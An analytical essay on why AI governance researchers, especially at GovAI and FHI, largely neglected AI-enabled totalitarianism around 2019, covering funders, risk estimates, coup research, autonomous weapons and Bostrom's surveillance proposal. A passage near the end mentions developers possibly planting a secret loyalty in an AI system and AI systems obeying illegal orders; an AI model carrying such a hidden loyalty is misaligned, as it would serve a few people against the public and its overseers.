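Open Philanthropy was one of GovAI's main funders, so it is the natural place to look for evidence that funding crowded the subject out. According to 80,000 Hours, the foundation had recommended around $2 billion in grants across all its causes by 2023 and was also 80,000 Hours' biggest supporter. GovAI and the field's main source of career advice therefore depended on the same foundation. If both ranked misalignment first, their agreement is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it would be from two unconnected organisations.

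Open Philanthropy took misalignment seriously, and its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, went on leave in March 2023 to explore working directly on AI safety. But he did not think misalignment was the only danger. For their misuse scenario, Clarke and colleagues cited his 2016 essay, which made the philanthropic case for work on AI risk. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also rejected the idea that the world would be fine once AI systems did what people wanted. He said that a head of state with really bad values would not necessarily become nice after gaining more power. He thought many such problems were getting too little attention.

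None of this shows how Open Philanthropy would have treated a proposal to study totalitarianism. GovAI's annual reports do not mention such a proposal, but they show that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could publish on subjects far from misalignment, such as women's suffrage and peace. It seems more likely that nobody asked for money to study AI and dictatorship than that somebody asked and was refused, but this is a guess.

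The evidence about the advisers is more direct. In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours ranked stable totalitarianism below its top problems because it knew of fewer good opportunities to work on the issue. It also expected that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end. It labelled the profile "exploratory", so the rating came from a fairly brief look at the subject.

A graduate who followed this advice would probably have worked on something else. The advice was also partly self-fulfilling, because a problem with no research groups offers few jobs, and if advisers send people elsewhere for that reason, nobody starts a group. But 80,000 Hours published the profile near the end of the period, so it is more useful as a record of an existing ranking than as an explanation for the lack of research in 2019.

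### How a low probability lowers a topic's rank

80,000 Hours compares problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are. If two outcomes would be equally bad, the more likely one counts for more. In the later version of its profile on stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours wrote that low likelihood was "the only reason" the problem might not be among the most important in the world.

Stephen Clare wrote that version, which 80,000 Hours first published on 19 June 2024. It came after the gap, so it cannot have influenced anyone's choice of research in 2019 or 2020. It is useful here as an illustration of how someone can think a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction and still recommend other work. Clare originally multiplied three probabilities:

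1. There is a 10% chance that AI will at some point give whoever controls it a decisive edge over their rivals.
2. There is a 3% chance that a totalitarian state will be the first to invent such a system, or that the first state to invent it will become totalitarian.
3. There is a 1% chance that this state will manage to use AI to entrench its rule perpetually.

The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which Clare rounded to 1 in 30,000. The risk changes in proportion to each factor, but some factors have more room to grow than others. The chance of a decisive edge can rise at most tenfold before it reaches 100%, while the chance of perpetual rule can rise a hundredfold. The table gives Clare's figures and some illustrative alternatives.

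| Assumption | Decisive edge | Totalitarian state | Perpetual rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's original figures | 10% | 3% | 1% | 1 in 33,000 |
| A decisive edge is as likely as not | 50% | 3% | 1% | 1 in 6,700 |
| Totalitarian control is ten times likelier | 10% | 30% | 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Perpetual rule is as likely as not | 10% | 3% | 50% | 1 in 670 |
| All three are somewhat higher | 30% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 330 |

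Someone could reach a much higher estimate without being very pessimistic. With probabilities of 30%, 10% and 10%, every step is still unlikely, but the result is a hundred times higher than Clare's. People who broadly agree about AI and politics could easily differ by this much without noticing, because few of them have ever had to say whether a 3% chance should be 10%.

Clare's 1% figure covers only perpetual rule, which is too narrow a category for comparing totalitarianism with extinction. By Ord's definition, a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it lasts much less than millions of years and people eventually escape from it, as long as humanity has by then lost almost all of its potential. Some regimes could meet that standard without lasting forever.

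David Althaus, who co-wrote the article on malevolent actors in 80,000 Hours' reading list, objected to the estimate. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. But he thought it considerably more likely, perhaps more than 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of it and cause enormous suffering indefinitely.

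Althaus also doubted one of Clare's reasons for optimism, that other countries would have strong incentives to resist a totalitarian superpower. He pointed out that autocracies often cooperate, as Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did. He guessed that autocracies now account for 20–25% of the world's economic output. If they kept that share and never reformed, they might control a similar share of the future, though Althaus himself called this extrapolation naive. Another commenter replied that Russia, Iran and North Korea have no common ideology and may stop cooperating once it no longer benefits them. Althaus feared that hatred of Western democracy would keep them cooperating.

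Clare and Althaus were partly estimating different things. Clare's original figure was for a state that gets far ahead of everyone else and then rules forever, while Althaus also counted regimes that never conquer their rivals. This makes a large difference to the probability and also affects how bad the outcome would be, since a world with one permanent tyranny and many free countries would not have lost everything.

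The revised profile, the closest thing to a considered reply from Clare, partly answers the objection. In it, 80,000 Hours put the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that a leader or group tries it at 25%, and the chance that they succeed at 5%, which gives about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. In this version the ruler no longer has to get the technology first, and one scenario is a large country that falls under permanent totalitarian rule while the rest of the world survives. Clare still expected most attempts to fail, partly because he expected other people to resist them, and he stressed how uncertain the numbers were.

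The revision raised the estimate about a hundredfold. The chance that someone uses the technology for tyranny rose most, about eightfold, while the chance of success rose fivefold and the chance of suitable technology rose two and a half times. 80,000 Hours' newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* (August 2024) puts the chance at "much less than 1%" and cites other people's estimates of up to 5%. The revised figure of 0.3% is much closer to Caplan's 5% than it looks, because Caplan's estimate covers a thousand years and the revised calculation covers roughly one century. If Caplan's risk is the same in every century, it comes to about 0.5% per century.

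These estimates affect how many people should study the subject. Suppose the value of one more researcher on a problem is inversely proportional to the number already working on it. Each problem should then get a share of researchers equal to its share of the total risk, if the outcomes are equally bad and equally preventable. A rough figure for misalignment comes from a survey cited in Dafoe's agenda, in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would be "extremely bad". If all of that 5% is misalignment, the revised estimate for totalitarianism would justify about six researchers out of every hundred, and the original estimate fewer than one.

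It would therefore have been reasonable to leave the subject alone on the original estimate, but the revised one justified a small team, and 80,000 Hours could not find even that in 2022 or 2024. Yet 80,000 Hours rated the subject "sometimes recommended" both before Clare's calculation and after the hundredfold revision. Its ranking probably depended less on any particular number than on a general impression that totalitarianism was the less likely danger. People who chose their research in 2019 had even less evidence to guide them.

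### What GovAI studied instead

Misalignment does not seem to have simply drawn researchers away from studying totalitarianism, since most of GovAI's output in 2019 and 2020 was about public opinion, strategic assets, standards and international security. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans about AI. Ding and Dafoe asked which technologies states have reason to treat as strategic. Peter Cihon studied how international standards could help countries coordinate, and Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more.

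The main difficulty for this explanation is that it doesn't account for how GovAI's researchers chose their topics. A political scientist who spends a year on a public opinion survey could have spent it on surveillance or autocracy instead. She was not lost to technical work on alignment, which she probably could not have done anyway. The priority on misalignment may have had an effect earlier, by sending talented students into computer science before they considered governance. That would help to explain why GovAI's team was so small.

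Dafoe did give one reason for postponing the subject. He said that domestic politics matters less on "short timelines", in which AGI (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most important tasks) arrives soon, such as within ten years. He did not explain why, but presumably he thought that inequality, public opinion and forms of government change slowly, so the decisions of a few laboratories and governments would matter more if AGI came quickly.

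This remark cannot explain much about GovAI's choices, because it covers the agenda's whole section on domestic politics, including public opinion, which was one of GovAI's main subjects in the next two years. Dafoe also did not present short timelines as likely. The expert forecasts he cited gave roughly a 10% chance of AI that outperforms humans at every task within a decade and a 25% chance within two, and he thought that more careful methods led to a similar answer. A one-in-ten chance of short timelines is only a small reason to give the section less weight. Some researchers may have given the early dates extra weight because somebody else can do the slower research later if AGI is decades away, but that reasoning should have led them to postpone the public opinion surveys too.

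Misalignment may still have had an indirect influence, through the fear of a race. Dafoe wrote that the risk from misaligned systems was likely "much greater if labs and countries are racing" to build them, because safety measures probably take time and money. A developer who fears that a rival will finish first has a reason to skip them. The strength of that reason depends on how much safety a developer gains from more money, talent, testing time and other inputs, a relationship Dafoe called the safety production function. If safety adds 1% to 10% to the cost of a system, a careful developer can afford it and stay competitive. If it costs more than the system itself, paying for it could lose the leader its advantage, and rivals may have to agree to slow down together.

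A political scientist who accepted this argument would have good reason to study treaties, standards and relations between great powers, and less reason to study what a government does to its own citizens. The agenda already has this emphasis. Its sections on race dynamics and on how to avoid or end a race together take up about five pages, compared with two for forms of government.

Dafoe also opened the agenda with a scenario in which a leading laboratory expects to develop superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months. His examples of those capabilities include lie detection and the manipulation of social networks, both of which would be very useful to a dictator. But the questions he drew from the scenario were about building AI safely, deploying it for the general benefit, and avoiding a race, and did not cover how the laboratory's own government might use lie detection.

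The fear of races explains some of GovAI's subjects better than others. It explains the work on standards well, because a laboratory loses less by being careful if its rivals have to follow the same rules. It also explains the work on strategic assets, since governments are more likely to race for a technology they consider strategic. It explains the work on public opinion less well. GovAI would have had good reasons to study international security even if nobody had worried about misalignment, because Dafoe listed great-power war as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

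Concern about AI races should also have led some people back to domestic politics. As Dafoe had noted, trends in domestic government could help shape China and the United States, the most likely participants in a race between states. A leader who does not answer to courts, voters or a free press may find it easier to take risks with safety, and one who expects AI to keep him in power for life has more to gain from winning. Researchers could have studied both possibilities as part of the work on races without first deciding that totalitarianism was as important as misalignment.

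Dafoe thought there was a vast range of work to do, and that researchers should specialise according to their "comparative advantage, interest, and insight". GovAI's political scientists mostly knew about war and diplomacy, so if they followed this advice, they would have published much the same work whether or not they thought misalignment was the greater danger.

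## Was the question too hard to research?

Perhaps GovAI's researchers took the danger seriously but saw no good way to study it. Totalitarianism is a huge subject, and nobody had broken the AI part down into questions one person could answer. The most worrying AI systems did not exist yet, so there was no data on them. Even with a good answer, a government or a company might not have known what to do.

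People in AI governance described similar problems at the time, but they were talking about the whole field. None of them seems to have said that totalitarianism in particular was too hard to study. Difficulty explains the gap only if totalitarianism was harder to study than the subjects GovAI did take up.

### The shortage of clear questions

Carrick Flynn recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, written in a personal capacity, Flynn (2017) argued that the field was stuck because its main questions were too tangled to study. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for work in an area where even the core concepts and methods are poorly defined. He thought few people were good at it and it was hard to tell in advance who would be. He held up Bostrom as the model and admitted he had tried it himself and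 failed. He expected much concrete policy work to stay on hold until disentanglement research had progressed, and he advised most newcomers to build skills and seek influential positions.

If Flynn was right, very few people could have started researching totalitarianism. But some of his reviewers questioned how central this kind of research was, and he thought they disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were available. His post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". One reader suggested asking experts outside the community, since most professors have office hours. That would have worked well for this subject, because political scientists had been studying dictatorships for decades.

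Dafoe's agenda came out eleven months later and did some of the disentangling, but unevenly. In the section on international political economy, he asks eleven questions, such as whether companies are patenting their AI innovations and whether countries could negotiate a global tax system. Section 4.1, on forms of government, is slightly longer, but he asks only one question there, about how far AI will make surveillance cheap and effective. On repression, he names the trends and asks for research on them in general terms. An economist could pick one of the eleven questions and start work, but someone interested in repression had to write the questions first. That would have put some people off, though a good political scientist could do it in a few weeks.

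### The shortage of safe recommendations

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect of reaching the goal could be positive or negative.

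He showed why this matters to a funder by comparing two grants of $1 million:

- The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.
- The second has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

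The risk of harm halves the value of the second grant, which may then fall below the funder's threshold. Research could recover some of that value. If a study found a version of the project with a 10% chance of harm instead of 20%, the expected value would rise to 30 units. Muehlhauser drew a similar conclusion, and the things he wanted to fund included research into which goals are worth pursuing.

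With totalitarianism, it was often unclear whether a policy would do good or harm. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue that invasive surveillance might be good and that opposing lethal autonomous weapons might be bad, though he stressed that they were only exploring the possibilities. He gave the regulation of such weapons as an example of a question with no clear answer. He thought one could safely make only three or four recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint international projects. None of these directly limits a government's power over its own citizens.

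The uncertainty remained a year later. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) reported spending hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, who agreed on very little. He thought there might even be less consensus than a few years before. He also found it hard to define research projects that would help settle these questions if the researchers did not share his focus on the long-term future. This could have mattered for research on totalitarianism, because most experts on the subject were outside his community.

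A commenter called weeatquince, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, replied that such work was neglected and fairly tractable. Weeatquince's examples of sensible policies included clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. People at GovAI and similar organisations had repeatedly told weeatquince that nobody was doing policy research or that it was somebody else's job. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions.

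Neither of them mentioned totalitarianism, and they may have had different kinds of work in mind. But private work that fails to persuade is weak evidence that a question is too hard to research, because outsiders cannot check or improve the argument. A published study of military procurement could have attracted criticism from lawyers and officers who know how armies buy weapons.

### Dafoe's case for building expertise

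Dafoe had another reason not to expect direct answers. In a September 2020 essay, he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written results, such as training people, giving them credibility and connections, and bringing new expertise into the field. He predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", although people would learn a lot from trying to write one.

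Dafoe's example was nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. When governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that Wells could not have known, including the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that the world needs experts who are ready to adapt when the moment comes and have the trust of the people in power.

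This supports studying totalitarianism early at least as well as it supports leaving it until later. Dafoe wrote that the best way to build the field may still be to produce good research. He also wanted a broad portfolio, and in the same essay he named robust totalitarianism as the extreme result of trends in inequality, automation and surveillance. By his reasoning, GovAI had good reason to recruit someone who knew about coups or authoritarian rule, even if that person's first papers settled nothing. GovAI described much of the field's work in 2020 as preparation for a "constitutional moment", when people might create long-lasting institutions. A specialist in how rulers evade constitutional limits would be useful then.

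### What a researcher could have done in 2019

Dafoe's claim that autonomous weapons could free a dictator from needing his soldiers' consent is a good test of how hard the subject was. It can be broken into several smaller questions. How often has the need for consent stopped a ruler, and whose refusal mattered? How many soldiers could a ruler replace with machines before this check stopped working? Which rules would preserve it?

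A researcher studying the history in 2019 could have started with data on coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a worldwide dataset, which Powell and Thyne kept up to date. The paper defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center, a social research centre at the University of Illinois, released another dataset in 2013. It distinguishes between successful coups, failed coups and mere conspiracies, and records what happened to the deposed leader.

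The data would also have supplied a baseline. According to a passage by Powell and Thyne quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Coups are less frequent these days, but more likely to succeed* (2016), there were 12 successful coups in each of 1963 and 1966, and attempts have declined since the mid-1960s. Officers were therefore removing fewer leaders long before autonomous weapons could have contributed, and a researcher who ignored this trend might later blame AI for it.

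These datasets answer only part of the question. An officer who refuses to fire on a crowd has not attempted a coup, so he does not appear in them. A ruler who expects his army to refuse may never give the order, in which case the check works but there is no event to record. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, complained that no global dataset recorded key facts about who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. Their own data filled this gap two years too late for our researcher. Data on disobedience by ordinary soldiers also came slightly too late and covered only Africa. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2020), in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950–2018*, found that mutinies rarely turn into coups but are associated with a higher risk of future coups.

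Case studies could have filled some of the gaps. In 1989 the commander of one Chinese army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government used other commanders. In 2011 Egypt's generals let President Mubarak fall, while most of Syria's officers stayed with President Assad. For each case, a researcher could have asked who refused, whether the ruler could find a substitute, and whether a machine could have done that person's job. The Chinese case suggests that a single refusal achieves little if someone else will obey, and autonomous weapons would always give a ruler that substitute.

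There was also a theory to build on. In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous, so they try to join whichever side they think everyone else will join. Singh examined ten coups in Ghana, sorting them by whether they came from the top, middle or lowest ranks. He also assembled data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and used 300 hours of interviews with participants.

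The same reasoning probably applies to an order to fire on a crowd. An officer who refuses alone may face a firing squad, but if most officers refuse, the ruler falls. Suppose a ruler needs a share *r* of his total force to put down an uprising, and a share *a* of that force consists of autonomous weapons that always obey him. The share of human soldiers who must also obey is then

*h* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

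If he needs half of the total force, the numbers are as follows.

| Autonomous share of the force | Share of soldiers who must obey |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% |

This is only a toy model, but its result is not obvious from Dafoe's one-sentence warning. The soldiers lose their veto when half of the force is autonomous, long before machines have replaced them all. If Singh is right, they could lose it even earlier, because an officer who knows that 40% of the force will obey no matter what has good reason to expect the crackdown to succeed, and therefore to join it. But autonomous weapons could also make a ruler easier to overthrow, because a plotter who captures the control system gets all of the machines at once.

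A reviewer in Australian Outlook criticized Singh's theory for assuming that both factions care most about avoiding bloodshed within the military, and for relying on statistical evidence about only two factors, rank and past outcomes. Senior officers may succeed more often because they command more firepower. If so, autonomous weapons matter more for the force they add than for their effect on what officers expect. And if soldiers hold back because they don't want to kill one another, a ruler could send machines against mutineers instead of soldiers. A researcher could have worked through both possibilities on paper.

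The human side of the problem was not settled either. In May 2019 a reviewer in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* called the difference between successful and unsuccessful coups "still largely undertheorized". This would have made it harder to reach firm conclusions about AI, but it also meant a newcomer could have contributed something useful.

### Rules for buying and controlling weapons

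The project could have ended with advice for democracies, which Dafoe thought were vulnerable too. Diplomats were already debating whether a human must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, but that rule would not preserve the check Dafoe described, because one loyal operator might supervise hundreds of weapons and approve every attack. Preventing a dictatorship depends on how many people must agree and how easily the ruler can replace them.

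A researcher could have proposed that any use of autonomous weapons inside the country require approval from officers who answer to different authorities. Armies could also keep separate command systems so that nobody controls all the weapons at once, and legislatures could limit the autonomous share of the forces available for domestic use. Judging by the toy model, that limit should be well below the share a ruler would need to suppress an uprising.

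It is also unclear whether these rules would do more good than harm. They might slow an army down in wartime, although limiting them to domestic use would avoid much of that delay. More seriously, officers who can easily refuse a dictator can also refuse an elected president, so rules that spread control over weapons might prevent some dictatorships but cause some coups. Unlike many of the questions Muehlhauser struggled with, though, this one has a long historical record, because countries have tried many ways of dividing control over their armed forces.

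### What had to wait for better AI

Some parts of the question were too hard to research in 2019. Nobody could test whether an AI system would refuse an illegal order, because no system could understand the order, consider its legality and plan how to carry it out. For the same reason, nobody could test whether training makes such refusals reliable, or whether a developer could give a system a secret loyalty. A researcher could have listed these possibilities, as a 2025 breakdown of coup risk later did, but could not have said how likely they were or which safeguards would work.

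It was also too early to estimate how many people a ruler would still need. Autonomous weapons need fuel, repairs and military intelligence, and a government needs tax collectors and engineers. As long as people do these jobs, they can refuse to do them. How quickly AI could take over this work depended on technical progress, and experts' forecasts of that progress differed by decades.

| Part of the question | Available in 2019 | Prospects in 2019 |
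|---|---|---|
| When have armies stopped a ruler? | Coup data, histories of uprisings | Good, with gaps on refusals |
| How many soldiers must obey as weapons become autonomous? | Theories of coordination | Good for theory, poor for exact numbers |
| Which rules would divide control over the weapons? | Military law and procurement rules | Good |
| How much of a state's work can AI do? | Forecasts | Poor |
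| Will AI systems refuse illegal orders? | No suitable systems | None |

A single political scientist could probably have made a respectable start on the first three in a year or two. GovAI had 21 researcher-years between 2018 and 2020, so this would have been a substantial but not impossible commitment.

### Equally speculative research went ahead

GovAI's researchers were willing to speculate. The Windfall Clause proposed that AI companies promise to share profits larger than any company had ever made, and six people worked on it. They had no data on such a company, but they could reason about why a firm would sign the promise and how a court would enforce it. They could have studied Dafoe's warning in the same way, by reasoning about how officers and soldiers would act.

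Funders did not avoid speculation either. The research that Muehlhauser had found especially informative included forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by computer copies of human minds. An army of obedient drones is no more speculative than that. Real data on surveillance also existed, and *AI-tocracy*, an economics paper published in 2021, used it.

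Researchers could work on particular questions before the field resolved its general confusion. GovAI had published dozens of studies over the years, yet a 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, still found a lack of clarity about the field's research programmes. If researchers could write about standards and public opinion despite that confusion, they could also have written about armies.

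The Windfall Clause had one practical advantage over a study of dictatorship. Researchers could take it to a few AI companies, and each could sign without waiting for a government to act. Ministries and legislatures would have to adopt rules on military procurement, and GovAI's researchers had less chance of influencing them. A government that already wanted to repress its citizens would ignore such rules. This could have made the subject less attractive to a small group that wanted practical results. Difficulty is therefore a good explanation for why the question had no full answer before 2023, but it does little to explain why nobody had made a first attempt at the history, the theory or the rules.

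## Was the subject politically awkward?

Researchers may also avoid a subject for fear of losing allies, invitations or funding. A study of AI-enabled totalitarianism in 2019 might have annoyed Chinese officials, AI companies, or colleagues who saw benefits in surveillance. But nobody from FHI or GovAI appears to have said publicly that they dropped or softened such a study for any of these reasons. The closest to direct testimony is a 2021 paper in which two researchers criticised the whole field, but it was not about totalitarianism.

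With so little testimony, it helps to separate three grades of claim. A claim is documented if somebody wrote it down or a record shows it, plausible if it fits what the people involved are known to have done, and conjectural if it merely could be true. Some of the sensitivities below are well documented, but nobody has documented that any of them stopped a particular piece of research.

### China and the fear of an arms race

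In 2018 a writer who wanted a current example of an authoritarian state using AI would probably have chosen China. An American official who read that AI could make the Communist Party's rule permanent might have decided that the United States had to build advanced AI first, even if that meant compromising some safety. The warning could therefore have made war and misalignment more likely.

Researchers were already worried about talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that both the race and the rhetoric about it could be dangerous, because either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated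 the argument, warning that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit that also funded GovAI, Ó hÉigeartaigh put rhetoric first among the things people could work on immediately.

All of this concerned talk of an AI race, which is different from a warning about dictatorship. The two subjects came closer in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), in which a team that included scholars in Beijing examined mistrust between East Asia and the West. CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, wrote in its summary that race narratives often accompany a belief in "fundamental and irresolvable differences" between the regions' values.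 An Oxford study of how AI could entrench one-party rule would have given readers a reason to hold that belief.

Something like the feared effect did occur. According to the AI Now Institute, the 2021 report of the American National Security Commission on AI presented China's use of AI as a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty and described the competition over AI as a competition over values. The institute agreed that concern about Chinese surveillance was urgent, but thought the commission had used it to make conflict seem inevitable and just. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the argument about rhetoric again, claiming that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

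So there is documentary evidence that people in the field worried about race rhetoric, and this worry plausibly made some of them careful about how they described Chinese repression. GovAI also had relationships to protect. In 2019 Dafoe spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Brian Tse, a policy affiliate, gave a talk on improving coordination with China. It is conjecture that anyone gave up a study of totalitarianism for either reason.

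GovAI's work is evidence against a general nervousness about discussing China. Ding followed his 2018 report with a chapter on the interests behind China's AI strategy, published by the US Air Force's Air University Press. His newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. According to GovAI, he and Helen Toner testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI that year.

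At most, then, the caution was selective. In 2018 Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding published a *Foreign Affairs* article with "the Dangers of Zero-Sum Thinking" in its title, and in 2019 Leung, Fischer and Dafoe argued that export controls were a poor tool for keeping an American lead in AI. None of GovAI's work on China was mainly about repression. That could be because the researchers were happy to write about China but didn't want to encourage an arms race, but it could also be because they knew more about technology policy than about the secret police.

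A study of AI-enabled dictatorship did not have to be about China either. A researcher could have asked how autonomous weapons would affect the American or British army. Someone who feared a race had a good reason to write such a study, because it might have weakened the case for racing. Victory is worth less to citizens if their own government can use the technology against them.

### The AI companies

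GovAI depended on the goodwill of AI companies for some of its influence. In 2018 it took part in three working groups at the Partnership on AI, and Bostrom attended an event for DeepMind's ethics fellows and an "AGI Weekend" held by Sam Altman of OpenAI. In 2019 two DeepMind researchers spoke at a public GovAI event in Oxford. Miles Brundage, a GovAI affiliate, worked at OpenAI, and other GovAI researchers later took jobs at AI companies. The Windfall Clause would have no effect unless companies signed it.

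A company with a large enough lead in AI could try to seize power, and researchers after 2023 named company leaders as possible plotters. Saying so in 2019 would have meant suggesting that a colleague's employer might overthrow the government. Researchers' ties to AI companies are documented, and they plausibly made people less willing to raise the possibility.

However, politeness towards companies gave researchers little reason to avoid writing about governments. Dafoe's warning was mostly about rulers who use AI against their own people, and a researcher could have pursued it without mentioning DeepMind or OpenAI. If anything, awkwardness about companies should have pushed researchers towards studying state repression. GovAI also published ideas that companies might dislike, including the Windfall Clause and a report on antitrust law. None of the funders it named in its reports for 2018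 and 2019 was an AI company.

These ties may help explain why so few people considered a coup from inside a company, but that is also conjecture. In 2018 the leading laboratories were much less powerful than they are now, so the idea may just have seemed far-fetched.

### Information hazards

A study of how a president could replace disloyal soldiers with machines might alert the public, but it might also give the president a plan. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, for instance by enabling someone to cause harm. He illustrates the dilemma with Szilard, who wanted other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Few would listen unless Szilard explained why, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea further. In a note, Bostrom adds that even work assessing risks can increase them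 in this way.

FHI's concern about information hazards is thus documented, but nobody seems to have given them as a reason for not publishing on totalitarianism. The idea that they discouraged such work is therefore conjecture, and hard to test. As Bostrom says about scientific secrets, truly successful attempts at suppression would not necessarily appear in the public record. Outsiders cannot tell whether Garfinkel held back his internal documents for safety or never found the time to polish them.

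Still, the concern may not have been a good reason for silence. In a 2019 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more, but they argued that researchers cannot assume the same about AI. A ruler who wants to become a dictator can hire advisers and plan in secret. The legislators, judges and officers who might stop him have to notice the danger in time and act together, so they depend much more on public knowledge. A general study of armies and autonomous weapons would probably have helped them more than him.

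The answer might be different for technical instructions, such as how to hide a secret loyalty inside an AI system, but nobody could have written those in 2019. By then GovAI had helped to produce the *Malicious Use* report, and Singh's book on how coups succeed had been on sale since 2014.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The most awkward fact inside FHI was that its director, Nick Bostrom, had argued in print for building the capacity for mass surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back after drawing it.

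He asks readers to imagine that Szilard had discovered an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Before long any science student could have destroyed a city. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually reach some level at which the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

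- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing highly illegal acts.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

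The case for surveillance rests on the possibility that weapons of mass destruction will become easy to make. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In 2019, that would have been over 7,000 people worldwide. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and controls on materials would fail if the materials were as common as glass and batteries. States would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch anyone preparing an attack.

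Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

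Surveillance and better policing at home do little if the danger is that states gain by striking first, so Bostrom also wants global governance strong enough to restrain states. He says that, for the purposes of his argument, a single superpower becoming dominant and imposing a solution in an emergency would in theory be enough.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". In a note he imagines an AI police force that suppresses all resistance while robots replace human workers, which is very close to the mechanism that worried Dafoe. But he says almost nothing about how likely any of this is, explaining that the downsides are already well known.

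His main concern is that a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days or hours of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, and admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent parties to approve each use might reduce the danger. He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so might lower the risk of totalitarianism. Even if it raised the risk, he thinks that might be worth accepting. He does not decide whether the benefits would outweigh the risks overall.

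Suppose a new system of control lowers the probability of devastation by *p* and raises the probability of lasting totalitarianism by *q*, and that lasting totalitarianism is *L* times as bad as devastation. If we ignore the system's other effects, it is worth building only if *p* > *Lq*.

Caplan put the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime at 5% overall and 25% if there were only one country, which gives an estimate of 20 percentage points for *q*. If such a regime is as bad as devastation, world government is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than 20 points. If the regime is three times as bad, the threshold is 60 points, and if it is five times as bad, no reduction is large enough. Caplan's numbers are very rough, and Bostrom's global governance might stop well short of a single state. But anyone judging the proposal needed an estimate of *q*, and improving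 on Caplan's would have meant studying totalitarianism.

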